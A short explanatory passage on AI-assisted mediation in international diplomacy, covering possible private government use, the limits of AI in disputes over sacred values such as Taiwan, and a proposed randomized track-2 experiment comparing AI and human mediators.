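Governments may already be using AI privately in their dealings with one another. Michigan Public reports that the US State and Defense departments are experimenting with their own systems. A diplomat who used a language model to prepare for successful talks would have little reason to say so, and no one has publicly credited AI with an agreement between great powers. The field is also very young. Konya and his co-authors thought their 2024 project might be the first to use language models to bridge divides during a high-stakes conflict.

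AI may be least suited to the hardest disputes. Jeff Seul, a mediator who teaches at Harvard, warned in the Belfer Center's *AI and the Future of Conflict Resolution* (2025) that AI has limits where a conflict involves sacred values or fundamentally different beliefs. China's claim to Taiwan partly involves such values and beliefs, so a program that looked for a fair exchange of concessions might not address the actual dispute.

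Researchers could learn more about AI mediation without testing it in a real crisis between governments. Retired American and Chinese officials already meet for unofficial talks, known as track 2. Organizers could give several groups of these officials the same imaginary dispute, and randomly assign half the groups an AI mediator and the rest an experienced human one. They could then see which groups reached agreement, and whether serving officials in both countries would accept the terms.
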